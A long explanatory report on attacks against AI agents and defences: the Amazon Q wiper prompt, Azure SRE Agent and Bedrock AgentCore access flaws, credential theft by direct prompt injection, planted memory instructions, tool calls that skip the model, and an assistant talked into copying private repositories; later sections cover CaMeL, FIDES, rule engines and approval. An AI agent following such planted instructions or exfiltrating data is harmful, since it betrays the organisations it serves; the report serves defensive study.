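| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removes the change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
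| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the incident |

The script copied the file only when building a release version, so tests on other builds ran the normal code and could not detect the file.

The added code was meant to launch Amazon Q's command-line agent when the extension started and give it the planted prompt. The agent would run with every tool approved in advance and would not ask the user any questions. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt's goal was to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The agent was to start in the user's home folder, skip hidden folders, log what it deleted and continue until it had finished. SC Media adds that it was to delete the cloud resources with AWS's own command-line tool.

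An injection detector that scans logs or web pages would not have caught the prompt, because it reached the agent as if the user had typed it. With approval switched off, the last safeguard would have been the model's refusal, and it is unknown whether the model would have refused. The intruder already had access and wanted the agent to do the damage, whereas in the Cline release an AI agent was probably how the intruder got in.

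AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that Amazon distributed the malicious code with the extension, but that a syntax error kept it from running or changing any customer's systems. The bulletin is AWS-2025-015, and the flaw is CVE-2025-8217. AWS-2025-016, which Amazon published two days later, is a separate bulletin about CodeBuild.

Other accounts say the code did run. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, says it ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line agent. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, also says the code ran on users' machines. These accounts are compatible with Amazon's main claim, since the agent never received the order to delete anything. But they show that the intruder ran code on customers'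 computers, and a simpler program that didn't depend on the agent might have worked.

AWS first wrote in its bulletin that somebody had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change and that the issue had not affected any end users. Two days later it revised the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had been part of a release. Amazon also told the press that it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted" (quoted in mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, 2025). It had fixed the extension four days before 404 Media's report but did not publish the bulletin until after the report. The intruder claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and McLaughlin concluded that Amazon failed that test.

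The intruder made the error, but nobody has confirmed that it was deliberate. None of Amazon's checks had stopped the code from reaching customers. Amazon withdrew version 1.84.0 and told anyone who had installed it to update, because that version still contained the code.

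## Access flaws in agent platforms: Azure SRE Agent and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The intruder who altered Amazon Q Developer got in through an ordinary access flaw in a build service. Platforms that host agents have had access flaws too. A platform has to control who can watch an agent work, who can give it instructions, and what the agent's own account can reach. Any of these controls can fail while the others hold, so a stranger can still read a company's conversations with its agent even if the agent ignores every planted instruction.

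### Strangers on Azure SRE Agent's live channel

Azure SRE Agent streams its activity over a live channel. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave, found a flaw (CVE-2026-32173) that let people from unrelated organisations connect to this channel and listen.

Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) explains the mistake. To connect, a program needed a token, a digital pass from Microsoft's login service, Entra ID. Microsoft had set up the login so that an account at any organisation using Entra ID could get a valid token. The channel checked that the token was genuine and intended for this service, but not whether the caller belonged to the organisation that owned the agent or had any role there.

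Everyone who connected to the channel received the engineers' prompts, the agent's answers and internal reasoning, and every command in full, along with its output. When the agent ran a routine task in Tsarimi's own test environment, the output included deployment credentials for live web applications. An eavesdropper needed only the web address of the target's agent, which was predictable, and about 15 lines of code. A free Azure account was enough, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*.

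This attack needed no prompt injection. The eavesdropper sent the agent nothing and the model did what its owner asked, so an injection detector would have had nothing to scan. Human approval would not have helped either, because the attacker did not need the agent to take any particular action. Even a read-only agent could have leaked any password that appeared in what it read.

Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told the publication that a typical flaw exposes one set of data, but an operations agent gathers logs, source code, incident details and sometimes credentials in one place. Intruders usually have to work hard to understand a network after they get in, he said, and the agent may already have done that work for them. He added that eavesdropping doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the infrastructure.

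Eavesdropping could also make prompt injection easier. Someone listening to the live channel could have watched the agent read a planted log entry, seen why it rejected the text, and tried again with better wording. There is no report of anyone doing this.

### What the fix could not undo

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10. It states that customers don't need to do anything and that Microsoft knows of no exploitation.

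Passwords leaked through the channel remained unsafe after it was closed, so Enclave advises organisations that used the agent during its preview, before the general release on 10 March, to treat that period as potentially exposed and review any credentials that passed through the agent's conversations or command output. This seems the safer advice, because Tsarimi writes that a connection left no trace on the victim's side, and customers therefore can't find out whether anyone was listening. For the same reason, the absence of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. Microsoft may have connection records, but its advisory does not mention any.

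### A second flaw with a higher score

Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830, on 6 August, but much less is public about it. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) says that a missing authorisation check (a check on what a user may do) let someone who could already log in gain higher privileges over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) gives the same description.

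The second flaw scored 9.9, although an attacker needed an account with at least low privileges to exploit it. The first flaw let an eavesdropper read data but not change it, while the second could also let an attacker change data and disrupt services, with effects beyond the agent itself.

Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, reports that Microsoft fixed the service itself and that nobody had published a working attack. Callahan attributes the flaw to the agent's "on-behalf-of" flow, which lets a service act with a user's permissions, and writes that an attacker would inherit the agent's permissions. Microsoft and INCIBE don't mention this mechanism in their descriptions, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If Callahan is right, the damage would have depended on the permissions each customer had granted.

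### AgentCorruption: credentials from a chat

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents, including public chatbots and internal assistants. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack on it called AgentCorruption. A conversation with one public agent could lead to control of every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region. (A region is one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its data centres.)

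Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which separates it from other agents. It needs credentials to use other AWS services. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the agent gets these credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that programs inside the virtual machine can query. The credentials are temporary and carry the permissions of the agent's execution role, the AWS identity under which it runs.

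The researchers built a simple agent with a ready-made tool for making web requests. They used direct prompt injection, asking the agent in the chat to fetch its credentials from the internal address and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running shell commands.

Here, the boundary between the agent's tools and the virtual machine's own credentials failed. A chatbot may need to fetch web pages, but it has no reason to let a visitor direct it to the address that provides those credentials. The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so once the researchers had them, they could continue from their own computer without having to get a model to act for them.

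Zenity built the public agent itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real chatbots would have complied. A more cautious model might have refused, and an agent without a suitable tool could not have sent the credentials. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the attack against real customers.

### One role for every agent

The stolen role was the default one, which covered AgentCore resources throughout the region, so the theft exposed more than the chatbot. The table shows how the researchers used the role's permissions, according to Cornelißen.

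| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| List groups of logs | Found every agent in the region and the identifiers of their memories |
| Download container images | Obtained the agents' source code and anything else stored with it |
| Call other agents | Reached internal agents that outsiders should not be able to contact |
| Read sessions and events | Read the private conversations of all users |
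| Create and delete events | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Fetch stored secrets | Obtained keys for connected services |

The permission to call other agents matters most for infrastructure agents. With the default role, a stranger could have used a public chatbot's credentials to send requests to the agent that manages a company's servers, even if the chatbot itself had no access to servers. The company may have reasonably regarded the server agent as safe because only its engineers were allowed to talk to it.

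The researchers planted instructions in other agents' long-term memories to open a certain web address before every answer and follow the directions there. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but the planted instructions remain, and an attacker can change the directions at the address at any time. Employees would keep talking to what looked like their usual company agent. Replacing the credentials and narrowing the role would not remove the planted instructions.

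These broad roles exist largely because they make a new agent easy to set up. According to AWS's guide to the AgentCore starter toolkit, the toolkit creates an execution role automatically if the developer does not name one. The guide lists instant setup as a benefit. A developer can therefore put a chatbot online without deciding that it should be able to read other agents' conversations. ServiceNow's automatic teams created a similar problem by connecting agents that nobody had deliberately linked.

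In April 2026, six months before AgentCorruption, Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 published a finding about these roles that it called "Agent God Mode". According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the toolkit's automatically created roles let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory, download all container images and call any other agent. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes reproducing the finding with two agents in one account, one malicious and one the victim. Zenity's main addition was showing that people with no AWS access could get in through an ordinary chat.

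The damage from two flaws in AgentCore's Python software development kit also depended on the execution role. BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileged access, described the flaws in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that an attacker who could choose the name of a software package to install could disguise a command as that name and run it inside the sandbox where the agent executes code. Attackers could bypass AWS's first fix, but a second fix closed that gap.

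The sandbox's isolation held, but it offered limited protection because the credentials were available inside the sandbox. The attack could expose them only if the customer had attached an execution role to the sandbox. BeyondTrust recommends not attaching one when the code doesn't need access to AWS.

### Expected and documented

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. By 14 February, AgentCore had switched to a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token before it can ask for credentials. This stops tools that can only fetch an address, but it probably protects less against an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because the agent could carry out both steps.

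AWS took longer to restrict the role's permissions. It told Zenity in late February that it was working on the underlying cause, but closed the first report in April as "informative", and the permissions were still the same in June. When Zenity checked again on 29 September, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or open AWS's store of secrets. Zenity's checks show only that AWS changed the permissions between 22 June and 29 September, although SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* says the excessive permissions lasted until at least September.

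AWS denies that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called Zenity's finding "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, because customers can replace the default role with a narrower one, and AWS makes them responsible for setting permissions. Its documentation says that automatically created roles are for development and testing. But Mitigant reports that AWS added this note after Unit 42's disclosure, which came months after Zenity had reported the role. AWS then removed the most dangerous permissions itself, which suggests that agents did not generally need them.

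A new default usually leaves existing roles alone. Customers who deployed agents before the change should therefore check the roles in their own accounts.

AWS has since put more emphasis on agent identity. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions. In December, Garman announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

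Separate identities make it easier to trace an action to one agent and to revoke that agent's access. They would not have stopped AgentCorruption on their own, because an agent with its own identity and the old default permissions could have reached the same resources. Garman's rule doesn't cover a public chatbot, because visitors are not employees and have no permissions for the chatbot to inherit. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that when the same company supplies the infrastructure and the agent platform, customers also need independent ways to test its controls.

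### Tool requests that skipped the model

The controls on who may instruct an agent normally include the model, which can refuse a request. A flaw in AgentCore let some users bypass this check. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented this flaw and related ones in software from Google and the web company Vercel at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, under the name CoreBreak.

Normally, the model reads a request, decides whether to use a tool, and writes a structured instruction naming the tool and its inputs, which the surrounding software then carries out. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) explains that a logged-in AgentCore user could put such an instruction into the last message of a request. The software accepted it as the model's own and ran the tool without calling the model, so the model's training and standing instructions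 had no effect.

AWS has rejected such messages since 31 July, and customers did not have to do anything. Strands, AWS's open-source software for building agents, still had a similar shortcut in early August. The shortcut is dangerous only in applications that let untrusted users submit structured messages or change the stored conversation. In all these cases, the attacker could use only the tools the agent already had.

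### Private code on an approved website

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, got the same kind of result in 2026 by talking to the model. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test of a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories and software build and release pipelines. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled, and the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories there.

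The testers needed only the chat, with no poisoned log or ticket. An outsider would first have to get into that chat, for example with a stolen employee account. The testers' story was true, since this was a security test, but the assistant had no way to confirm it, and a criminal could type the same sentence.

The company's list of approved websites included GitHub, which the assistant could hardly have done its job without. But anyone can open a GitHub account, and a list of approved sites does not distinguish the company's account from a stranger's. The PromptLogger files exploited the same weakness by sending prompts to legitimate services.

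The token made the theft harder to stop because the assistant read the private code with its own permissions but used the testers' token to write it to their repository. Limiting where the assistant's own GitHub account could write would not have prevented this. The company would have needed a control that recognised the destination account or rejected credentials supplied in the chat. Garman's rule could also have helped, but only if the account the testers were using had no right to read the private repositories.

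## CaMeL: planning actions before reading untrusted data

In most of the attacks on logs, alerts and tickets, the agent read the attacker's text while still deciding what to do. In CaMeL, a 2025 proposal from Google DeepMind, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

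CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea that an agent should use two language models, which he recalls proposing in 2023 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

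Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though it never read the notes. CaMeL adds a third component, an interpreter, to catch this.

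### From a request to a program

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to review the requests that the company's firewall blocked overnight and post a summary for the security team. Tenet's Cloudflare attack exploited a task like this. In CaMeL, the planning model sees the engineer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no logs. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

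```
blocked = get_blocked_requests("last night")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these requests", blocked)
post_message("security-team", summary)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the log and stores it in a variable. The second gives the log to the quarantined model, which can only return text, and the third posts that text.

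The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. The log contains text from outsiders, and the summary derives from the log, so the interpreter tags both as untrusted. Tags can also record who may read a value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules the company has written. One rule might allow untrusted text in an internal message, while another might forbid changing the domain's DNS records to a value that came from a log. If the rules don't allow an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it.

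Suppose one blocked request contains a fake scanner finding that calls for a DNS change. The protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. Even if the quarantined model treats the finding as real, it has no tools, and the program has no line that changes DNS. The agent may have a connection that could make the change, as Tenet's target did, but the task didn't require it, and the planning model never sees the text that calls for it.

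### What planted text can still do

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths in a plan determined by trusted information. This restricts the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that its summary is true. The fake finding can still appear in the security team's channel, and an engineer who believes it may change the DNS record by hand. CaMeL therefore offers little protection when an assistant only explains logs, or when an agent reports AIOpsDoom's false diagnosis to a person.

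A false value can also do damage without changing the plan. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that follows the steps the user intended but goes to a bank account the attacker chose. CaMeL's rules are meant to stop this, but somebody has to write them correctly and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this burden as a limitation and say that prompt injection is not solved.

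If the plan contains a choice, planted text can influence which branch the agent takes. An engineer might ask the agent to take a page offline if the log shows an attack on it. Anyone who can make the log show an attack can then cause the agent to take the page offline. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the plan already contained both branches.

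CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the engineer pastes the fake finding into a new request, the planning model treats the attacker's text as the engineer's own. A malicious tool description can influence the plan before any tool runs, as *SPA* points out, so third-party MCP servers remain a risk.

Researchers are still working out how to state such guarantees precisely. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby (2026) argues that existing designs, including CaMeL, offer no sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes judging an agent by what an injection adds. Under this standard, the agent may disclose what its plan discloses anyway, but an injection must not make it release other secrets.

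### The cost in tasks and tokens

These defences are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging accounts, and attacks planted in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, by which they meant its security problem, but the defence makes the agent less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this kind have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

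Other researchers got much worse results when they reran CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Its researchers had an interest in their own design doing better, and an adapted version can fail tasks for reasons unrelated to CaMeL's design. For example, the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding the exact output format to every tool description, as the original CaMeL tests also did.

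CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents share, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

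But the newest models also need the defence less, at least against standard attacks. On a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. They warn that the last figure doesn't show immunity, because attackers who adapt their text have beaten every leading model in large tests. The stronger reason to use CaMeL is to defend against attackers like Tenet, who can keep rewriting the text for one target.

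### Six patterns for limiting an agent

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate an agent's decisions from untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What remains open |
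|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Planted text can change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get a wrong answer about itself |
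| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | The variables can hold false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still alter the content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Instructions in the retrieved data |

An infrastructure agent could combine several of these patterns. It could use map-reduce to classify a thousand log entries one at a time, so that a poisoned entry could not affect the result for any other entry. An action selector would suit a chatbot that only restarts test servers.

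### FIDES: labels instead of a fixed program

Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility by letting the planning model choose each step after the previous one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

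T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The agent's conversation has a label too. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable, so the conversation stays trusted. The planning model can have a quarantined model process the variable, or it can read the text directly. Reading it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the rules then block consequential actions, such as a bank transfer.

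As a middle option, FIDES also lets the planning model ask the quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no, or a choice from a short list. An attacker may control the answer, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a company might let the agent act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues found that none of the attacks they ran on AgentDojo genuinely succeeded with these rules on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without any attacks.

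| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the travel figure to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks this since an outsider might have written the file. It would also block an agent from following repair steps in a ticket.

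### When one agent briefs another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, built a team of three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinator got information about job applicants from a database agent and sent a summary in a message to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the notification agent treated the coordinator's message as its user's request. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

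Sentry's Seer passed a planted fix to Cursor in much the same way. The researchers propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. In their tests on the adapted AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

This remedy would be awkward when one agent diagnoses a fault and another repairs it. The repair agent would receive an instruction to apply the recommended fix, but the fix would be hidden in a variable that its planning model isn't allowed to read, so the model couldn't plan the repair.

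### "Fix whatever you find"

A single agent has the same difficulty if the engineer asks it to review the blocked requests and fix whatever it finds. The planning model can't write that program in advance, because the right repair depends on the log. If it reads the log before deciding, the attacker's text can influence the decision. It could instead list possible repairs as branches, but the attacker can then steer which one the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses branches for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a single plan with loops and branches for what the agent may encounter, so the approach works only for situations the planner can foresee.

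Pasquini and colleagues raise this objection in their work on AIOpsDoom, arguing that defences based on rules or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, don't carry over easily to incident response, which is open-ended, loosely defined and takes many stages. They didn't test CaMeL, but later results on other kinds of tasks support their argument.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in shopping, code repositories and daily life. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. It also let no attacks through, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completed no tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks on it succeeded.

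CaMeL's score of zero on *AgentDyn* is partly due to the test's design, because Li and colleagues made every task require a change of plan along the way. They count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so AgentDojo is biased towards fixed plans about as much as *AgentDyn* is biased against them. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL also needs extensive rules for each new set of tasks. DRIFT, a defence that starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through under 1% of the attacks.

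The best reply to Pasquini and colleagues is that the open-ended part of incident response is mostly reading. An agent can follow the evidence wherever it leads, as long as its conclusions are limited to a few fixed options before they can change a system. In a design like FIDES, the quarantined model could choose between restarting the application, undoing the last release and paging an engineer. An attacker could then cause a needless restart, but could not get the agent to add a malicious software source. The quarantined model could also look for clues in the text that AIOpsShield hides, such as whether the failing usernames all contain an unusual character.

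Repairs that are not on the list would go to a person. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, tried to keep such interruptions rare with PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules. It can ask a person to approve a single action, or to vouch for a piece of text so that the agent may act on all of it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the person can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

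Vouching suits a runbook or a colleague's email much better than a firewall log, which consists largely of text from people the company has just blocked. The engineer would have to approve each change in a repair based on such a log. The reply therefore gives up unattended repair of unforeseen faults, which is much of what vendors are selling. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that loss because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and would rather build narrower agents that can. How much a company would lose depends on how many of its incidents a short list of repairs can resolve. The tests of PRUDENTIA don't measure that, because they used office, banking, travel and website tasks.

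## Permissions, human approval and network limits

If an agent is allowed to make only a short list of repairs, something other than the model has to enforce that list. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that this is unlikely to change. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It can't enforce the separation of instructions from data that fixed SQL injection, so there may never be a complete fix. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the agent has, and if they can't tolerate the worst result, a language model may be wrong for the job.

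The model will sometimes follow injected instructions, so the defences below limit the damage it can then do. Each one also makes the agent less useful.

### Read-only access and separate identities

An agent with read-only access cannot downgrade a database or redirect a company's email, whatever instructions it reads. It can still mislead an engineer or leak what it sees. Read-only access also means that a person has to carry out every repair.

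Some designs make only part of the system read-only. *AOI* (2026) describes a cloud agent in which one component investigates but cannot change anything, and another makes repairs through a controlled gate. After training, the agent solved an average of 42.9% of 63 unfamiliar test tasks in a single attempt, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that fails more than half the time needs a gate on its repairs even if nobody is attacking it.

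David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a firewall log would then have no privileges, like the strangers whose traffic the firewall blocked. According to The Record, the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For infrastructure agents, the rule would mean read-only access in any investigation that involves public logs.

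Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials limits what a thief can do with stolen ones. The intruder at Cline used a token that should have been revoked eight days earlier; a token that expired after an hour would no longer have worked. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, gives each agent a digital certificate when it starts and lets it contact only the services it needs. It also keeps passwords in the containers that run the tools, separate from the process that drives the model. Because the model never receives the passwords, planted text can't get it to reveal them.

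The burden is mostly administrative, since somebody has to keep track of the agents' identities and what each may do. Identity checks also don't detect a fooled agent. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent can authenticate correctly and still act outside its task.

### Rules that sort commands by risk

A company that wants its agent to make some changes can put a rule engine between the model and its tools. The engine is ordinary software that checks each proposed action and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve or reject. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes. The paper gives specific rules but reports no measurements.

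A good permission rule has to cover a tool's inputs as well as the tool itself. For example, changing how many copies of an application are running is a routine repair, but setting the number to zero shuts the application down. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Deep Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use but did not check the inputs by default. It also cites a study of agents' rule files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching technical control, so they depended on the model's cooperation.

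The policy below, adapted from Podala Narasimha's, is for an agent that looks after an online shop's cloud account.

| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read logs, metrics and ordinary settings | Runs automatically |
| Read stored passwords and keys | Refused |
| Draft a change for somebody to review | Runs automatically |
| Restart an application or change its number of copies | Needs approval |
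| Install, upgrade or downgrade software | Needs approval |
| Delete anything, or reduce an application to zero copies | Refused |
| Change roles, permissions or this policy | Refused |
| Anything else | Refused |

Podala Narasimha's version is less strict outside production. Most changes to development systems run automatically, and deletions there need only approval. It also enforces overlapping rules in a gateway in front of the tools and in Kubernetes, so an intruder who steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway is still subject to the Kubernetes rules.

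### A planted request to widen a role

Suppose a visitor plants an error message that blames failed payments on missing permissions and recommends giving the agent's role full access to the account. The model is misled and proposes the change. The rule engine blocks the proposal because it would change a role. The engine doesn't evaluate the diagnosis, so a convincing one makes no difference. The proposal also never reaches an engineer, who might approve it when tired.

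The rule depends on a complete list of actions that widen access, and some of them don't look like role changes. An agent might start a new machine that runs under a more powerful role. On some Kubernetes services, it might widen its own cloud permissions by editing an annotation, a short note attached to its account. Podala Narasimha therefore proposes that a separate team control the link between that account and the cloud. In Straiker's ransomware demonstration, the agent only had to create a privileged container.

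Missing permissions are a common cause of genuine faults, and an agent that refuses every role change has to leave all of these faults to people.

### A planted request to downgrade software

An attacker could also use a planted message to blame the newest version of the database and recommend the previous one. The engine holds the rollback request for approval rather than refusing it, because undoing a recent update is often the right repair. In AIOpsDoom's trials, rolling back to an older version was the most successful of the three harmful repairs.

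In Podala Narasimha's design, the engineer sees who or what made the request, the agent's reasons, the exact inputs and a preview of the change. The preview correctly shows that the database will move to an older version. The reasons are less reliable, because the agent may have taken them from the attacker. An engineer who relies on them may approve the change because the attacker wrote a persuasive explanation.

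The engineer needs evidence from sources that a website visitor can't write to. The deployment history shows whether anybody updated the database shortly before the payments began to fail. Public lists of security flaws show whether the older version is safe to run. A test copy of the shop could show whether the downgrade fixes the fault. The first two checks take minutes, but the third may take an hour, during which customers can't pay.

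Some of these checks don't need a person. The engine could reject any version with a known serious flaw, and any software from outside the company's own approved store. Those two rules would have blocked two of AIOpsDoom's three repairs, the downgrade and the malicious software source. The third, weakening a security setting, is harder to cover because somebody has to list the settings in advance. Rules also can't check whether a permitted change is wise, so an attacker could still cause an outage by getting approval for an unnecessary downgrade to a version with no known serious flaw.

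### How carefully people check

Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue among the remaining risks but gives no figures for it. There is only indirect evidence from the README reviewers who missed every malicious step and the security staff who admitted to Thurner and colleagues that they skipped checks. Neither study involved engineers approving an agent's requests, so neither shows how often people approve them without looking.

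There is good reason to expect engineers to approve a high proportion of malicious requests. Suppose that one approval request in a thousand is malicious and an engineer handles twenty a day. The engineer would see a malicious request about once every ten working weeks, after 999 harmless ones. A company can make requests rare enough to get some attention by letting agents read data without approval and blocking the most harmful actions outright. Telling engineers to concentrate would do little.

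Even a careful approval can authorise more than the engineer intended. According to Shah and Kathrotia, an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact tool call and makes it expire, so the agent can't use it for anything else. To prevent repeats, the system also has to count how often the agent uses each approval and store the count where the agent can't alter it.

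An agent can do similar damage by repeating a repair that doesn't work. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker. The proposed remedy is a circuit breaker, which hands the incident to a person after several failed repairs, several refusals, or a change that didn't improve the original symptom. A run of refused or failed tool calls may also reveal an attack before it succeeds, since attackers usually have to refine their text, as David C notes.

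### Blocked outbound connections

A network rule can stop attacks like those through Sentry and Datadog even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can reach only the tool gateway, the language model and the DNS service. Code the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox with no internet access.

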